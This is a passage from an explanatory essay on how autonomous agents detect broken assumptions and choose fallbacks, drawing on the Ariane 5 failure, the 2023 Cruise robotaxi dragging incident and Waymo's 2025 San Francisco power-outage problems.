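Engineers can also make some actions reversible for a while. An email can wait in the outbox for ten minutes, and deleted files can stay in a recycle bin for a month. Like the robot's stopping distance, this delay has to allow for late detection. If the museum's agent empties the recycle bin every hour but checks the copies every two hours, it will permanently delete some originals before the alarm sounds.

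### Alarms that don't name a cause

An alarm that identifies the failed assumption can lead to a specific response. The patrol aircraft skipped a location after "goFailed" and ended its mission after "abnormalDrift". The monitor that Obi and colleagues describe also records the action, the time and the exact condition that failed, which helps people fix the problem. But the failed condition isn't always the cause. For example, the GPS program reported a negative timestamp when the cause was an extra column of altitudes.

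An OOD score or a conformal martingale usually shows only that something is odd, so the agent doesn't know which of its assumptions it can still rely on. That makes replanning or continuing under a weaker guarantee risky. A safe stop or a handover is usually better because it depends on fewer assumptions.

A quick diagnosis can be better still. Suppose the rower's strokes start to fall short, and there is a 20% chance of a leak and an 80% chance of a headwind. Turning back means a loss of 10 units. Rowing on means a loss of 2 in a headwind and 100 with a leak, or 21.6 on average, so turning back is better. But if checking the hull for water adds a loss of 1 unit and reliably reveals a leak, the rower can check first and turn back only if there is one, which reduces the average loss to 4.6.

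*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, by some of the researchers behind fallback-safe MPC, uses a fast detector to flag anything unusual and a slower LLM to decide whether it matters and which fallback to use. The controller keeps several fallbacks possible while the LLM reasons, which takes room as well as time. The robot in the braking example would travel 45 metres during three seconds of reasoning, so it would need 75 metres of clear road instead of 30, or it would have to start slowing down before the LLM had finished.

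## What if the fallback rests on a false assumption too?

A fallback is also a plan, so it has its own background assumptions, which can fail too. In each of the following cases, a machine detected something unusual and responded as its designers intended, but the response caused or worsened harm.

### Ariane 5: an identical backup

On 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement. The rocket had two units with identical hardware and software, one in control and the other running as a backup. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

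The false assumption was about an internal value that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this value to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Seven variables could have overflowed this way. To limit the computer's workload, the engineers protected four of them and left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed each was physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

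The backup unit detected the overflow 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. As its specification required for any such error, it shut down its processor. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The active unit also sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

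Shutting down a unit and relying on its twin assumes that the fault is a random hardware failure. If a chip burns out in one unit, the same chip in the other is probably fine, but a design error affects both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several components that are supposed to back each other up.

Suppose each unit has a random fault on 1 flight in 1,000, independently of the other. Both then fail on 1 flight in a million. If a shared design error also disables both on 1 flight in 10,000, double failures become about 100 times as common. When the active unit fails, the chance that the backup has also failed rises from 0.1% to about 9%. On Ariane 5 that chance was far higher, because the planned trajectory itself caused the overflow.

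The overflow alone would have done no harm. The calculation that overflowed helped to align the units before launch and had no purpose in flight. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because this had allowed Ariane 4 to restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which happened once, in 1989. The Inquiry Board concluded that stopping the processors "finally proved fatal", and it recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best estimates. That is good advice for a rocket, which can't fly without attitude data, but the receiving computer also has to know that the estimates are doubtful, or it will treat them as normal data even though the sensor has detected a failure.

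Different backup software might not have saved the flight. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so a second team working from the same document could have made the same mistake.

### Cruise: pulling over after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, drew further safety lessons from it.

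As the taxi crossed the junction, its software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter its path, but not whether the two would collide. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and ran over her.

The software correctly detected a collision. It didn't have to recognise a person, because it responded to anything other than a vehicle as if it were a person. But it worked out the point of impact from tracking data recorded just before the collision, when only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors. As a result, it classified a frontal impact as a side impact.

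Because of this error, the taxi was to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It came to rest, started moving again about a twentieth of a second later, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The decision to pull over rested on the assumptions that the software had interpreted the crash correctly, that nobody was under the taxi, and that the map was correct. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not count that position as a place to stop.

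Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them and suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. He also objects to the term "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for the stopped state that such manoeuvres aim for, because the risk in that state isn't necessarily minimal.

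A simpler check finally stopped the taxi. It compared wheel speeds, so it didn't depend on interpreting the crash correctly. The pedestrian's legs had interfered with the left rear wheel, making it turn by a different amount from the others. This discrepancy put the taxi into a degraded mode 5.8 seconds after the impact, and it stopped three seconds later. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

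### Waymo: too many requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis normally rely on traffic lights, which were dark across much of the city.

The cars detected the dark lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

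Asking for help depended on the requests not all coming at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and it says they worked in smaller outages. By December, it had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). At a later hearing, covered in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, the company said about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide.

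A fixed number of staff can quickly become a bottleneck. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars are on the road and 70 staff can each answer one request a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every two hours. The staff receive about 8 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. In a power cut, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can then keep only 700 cars moving, because 700 moving cars produce 70 requests a minute. The other 300 are stationary at any moment, and each waits more than four minutes. With 2,000 cars, still only 700 would be moving, and the other 1,300 would each wait almost 19 minutes.

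CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed, cutting the cars off from their base, and that there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. If both explanations are right, the power cut increased the cars' need for help and also disabled the network they used to ask for it.

Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars therefore depend less on remote staff, but more on accurate outage data and their own decisions. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says the federal government needs to make sure there are backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail. Backup staff would help only if the cars could still reach them and there were enough of them to handle requests from a whole fleet at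 once.

### What makes a good fallback?

The cases suggest that a fallback should need strictly less than the plan it replaces, should not fail for the same reason as the plan, and should still work when many agents use it together.

| Case | Did it need less? | Did it avoid the cause of failure? | Did it work for many agents at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | No, the backup needed everything the active unit needed | No, both units had the same software and trajectory | Not tested, as there was one rocket |
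| Cruise | Slightly, but even a short, slow drive needed tracking and a map | No, the faulty tracking data also determined the response | Not tested, as there was one taxi |
| Waymo | No, it also needed a free member of staff and a connection | Perhaps not, if the power cut also disabled the network | No |

A fallback needs strictly less than the plan if the plan depends on every assumption the fallback depends on, plus at least one more. Such a fallback works whenever the plan's assumptions hold, and sometimes when they don't. But it is useful only if it doesn't depend on the assumption that has failed. Pulling over required less than driving across the city, but it still required clear space around the taxi, which the crash had put in doubt.

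As a strict rule, this would exclude some good fallbacks. A parachute has to open, which the plan of landing normally does not require. It is still worth carrying, because an engine failure doesn't make the parachute any less likely to open. What matters is the probability that the fallback works given that the alarm has sounded:

Pr(B holds | alarm)

Testing the fallback under ordinary conditions can make this probability look much higher than it is. On Ariane 4, the same type of inertial unit had never failed in this way, and Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages.

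The assumptions also have to include those about other people. Stopping in the road, for example, is safe only if nobody urgently needs to get past. An emergency stop depends on less than pulling over does, and it would have been the better response after the Cruise collision. But during the power cut, stopped cars were the problem. According to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire.

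### Does every fallback need its own fallback?

If a fallback can fail, it seems to need a monitor and a second fallback. The second fallback also has assumptions, so it seems to need a third, and so on without end. Each monitor adds assumptions too.

A chain of fallbacks can end if each one needs fewer assumptions than the one before. If the original plan needs ten written assumptions, the chain can have at most ten steps. The last fallback can be a state that relies on so few assumptions that further protection is hardly worthwhile, such as a parked car with its brakes on or a file-copying agent that has stopped before deleting anything.

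Cruise's cars had a chain of this kind for malfunctions, which the company described in a filing as a series of degraded states. After a minor malfunction, a car could finish its trip and return for repair. After a worse one, it would pull over. If the main driving system had partly failed, a secondary system would slow the car gradually and steer it away from places such as intersections. If the main system had failed completely, the car would stop quickly in its lane.

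Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision, and the taxi was not in a degraded state beforehand. It had misinterpreted the crash, and no step in the chain directly addressed that error. The difference in wheel rotation triggered one of the lower steps only after the taxi had started dragging the pedestrian. A chain of fallbacks therefore also depends on a trigger that moves the agent to a lower step in time.

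The counting argument is also incomplete because it covers only written assumptions. Removing all ten would still leave the ones nobody thought to write down, as with McCarthy's rowboat. In practice, engineers have to stop adding fallbacks when the next one would do more harm than good. In the earlier example, a shared design error disabled both units on 1 flight in 10,000. A third unit that rescued half of those flights would save 1 flight in 20,000, but if its own faults destroyed 1 in 10,000, the rocket would be safer without it. Safeguards can cause such losses, as on Ariane 5, where the rule for handling errors turned a harmless overflow into one that destroyed the rocket.

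### When there is no safe place to stop

Some agents have no fallback that relies on only a few assumptions. A rocket can't pause in the air, and restarting its inertial units in flight was not feasible because a restarted unit could hardly recalculate the rocket's attitude. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so even its last fallback requires some control, enough height or power, and somewhere to land.

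Whether a safe state exists can depend on what the fallback has to protect. Ariane 5's last resort was a self-destruct system, which worked as designed about 4 kilometres up. The debris fell on mangrove swamp and savanna near the launch site. Destroying the rocket could limit the danger to people on the ground but could not save the mission, and an aircraft with passengers has no equivalent fallback.

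Software agents can get into the same position halfway through a transaction. Suppose an agent is switching a family to a cheaper home insurance policy. After cancelling the old policy, it discovers that the price it found for the new one is out of date. If it stops, the house is uninsured, but if it continues, it may buy a policy the family can't afford. If it had bought the new policy first, it could have stopped at any point without leaving the house uninsured, though the family would have paid double premiums for perhaps a few days.

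Changing the order doesn't always help. When two strangers exchange money for goods, one usually has to go first, and a rocket has to leave the ground before it can reach orbit. In such cases, the agent has to check its assumptions, including those of its fallback, before it commits. According to the Inquiry Board, a ground test that fed the inertial units simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the error. Nobody ran one, mainly because the units' specification didn't include the trajectory.
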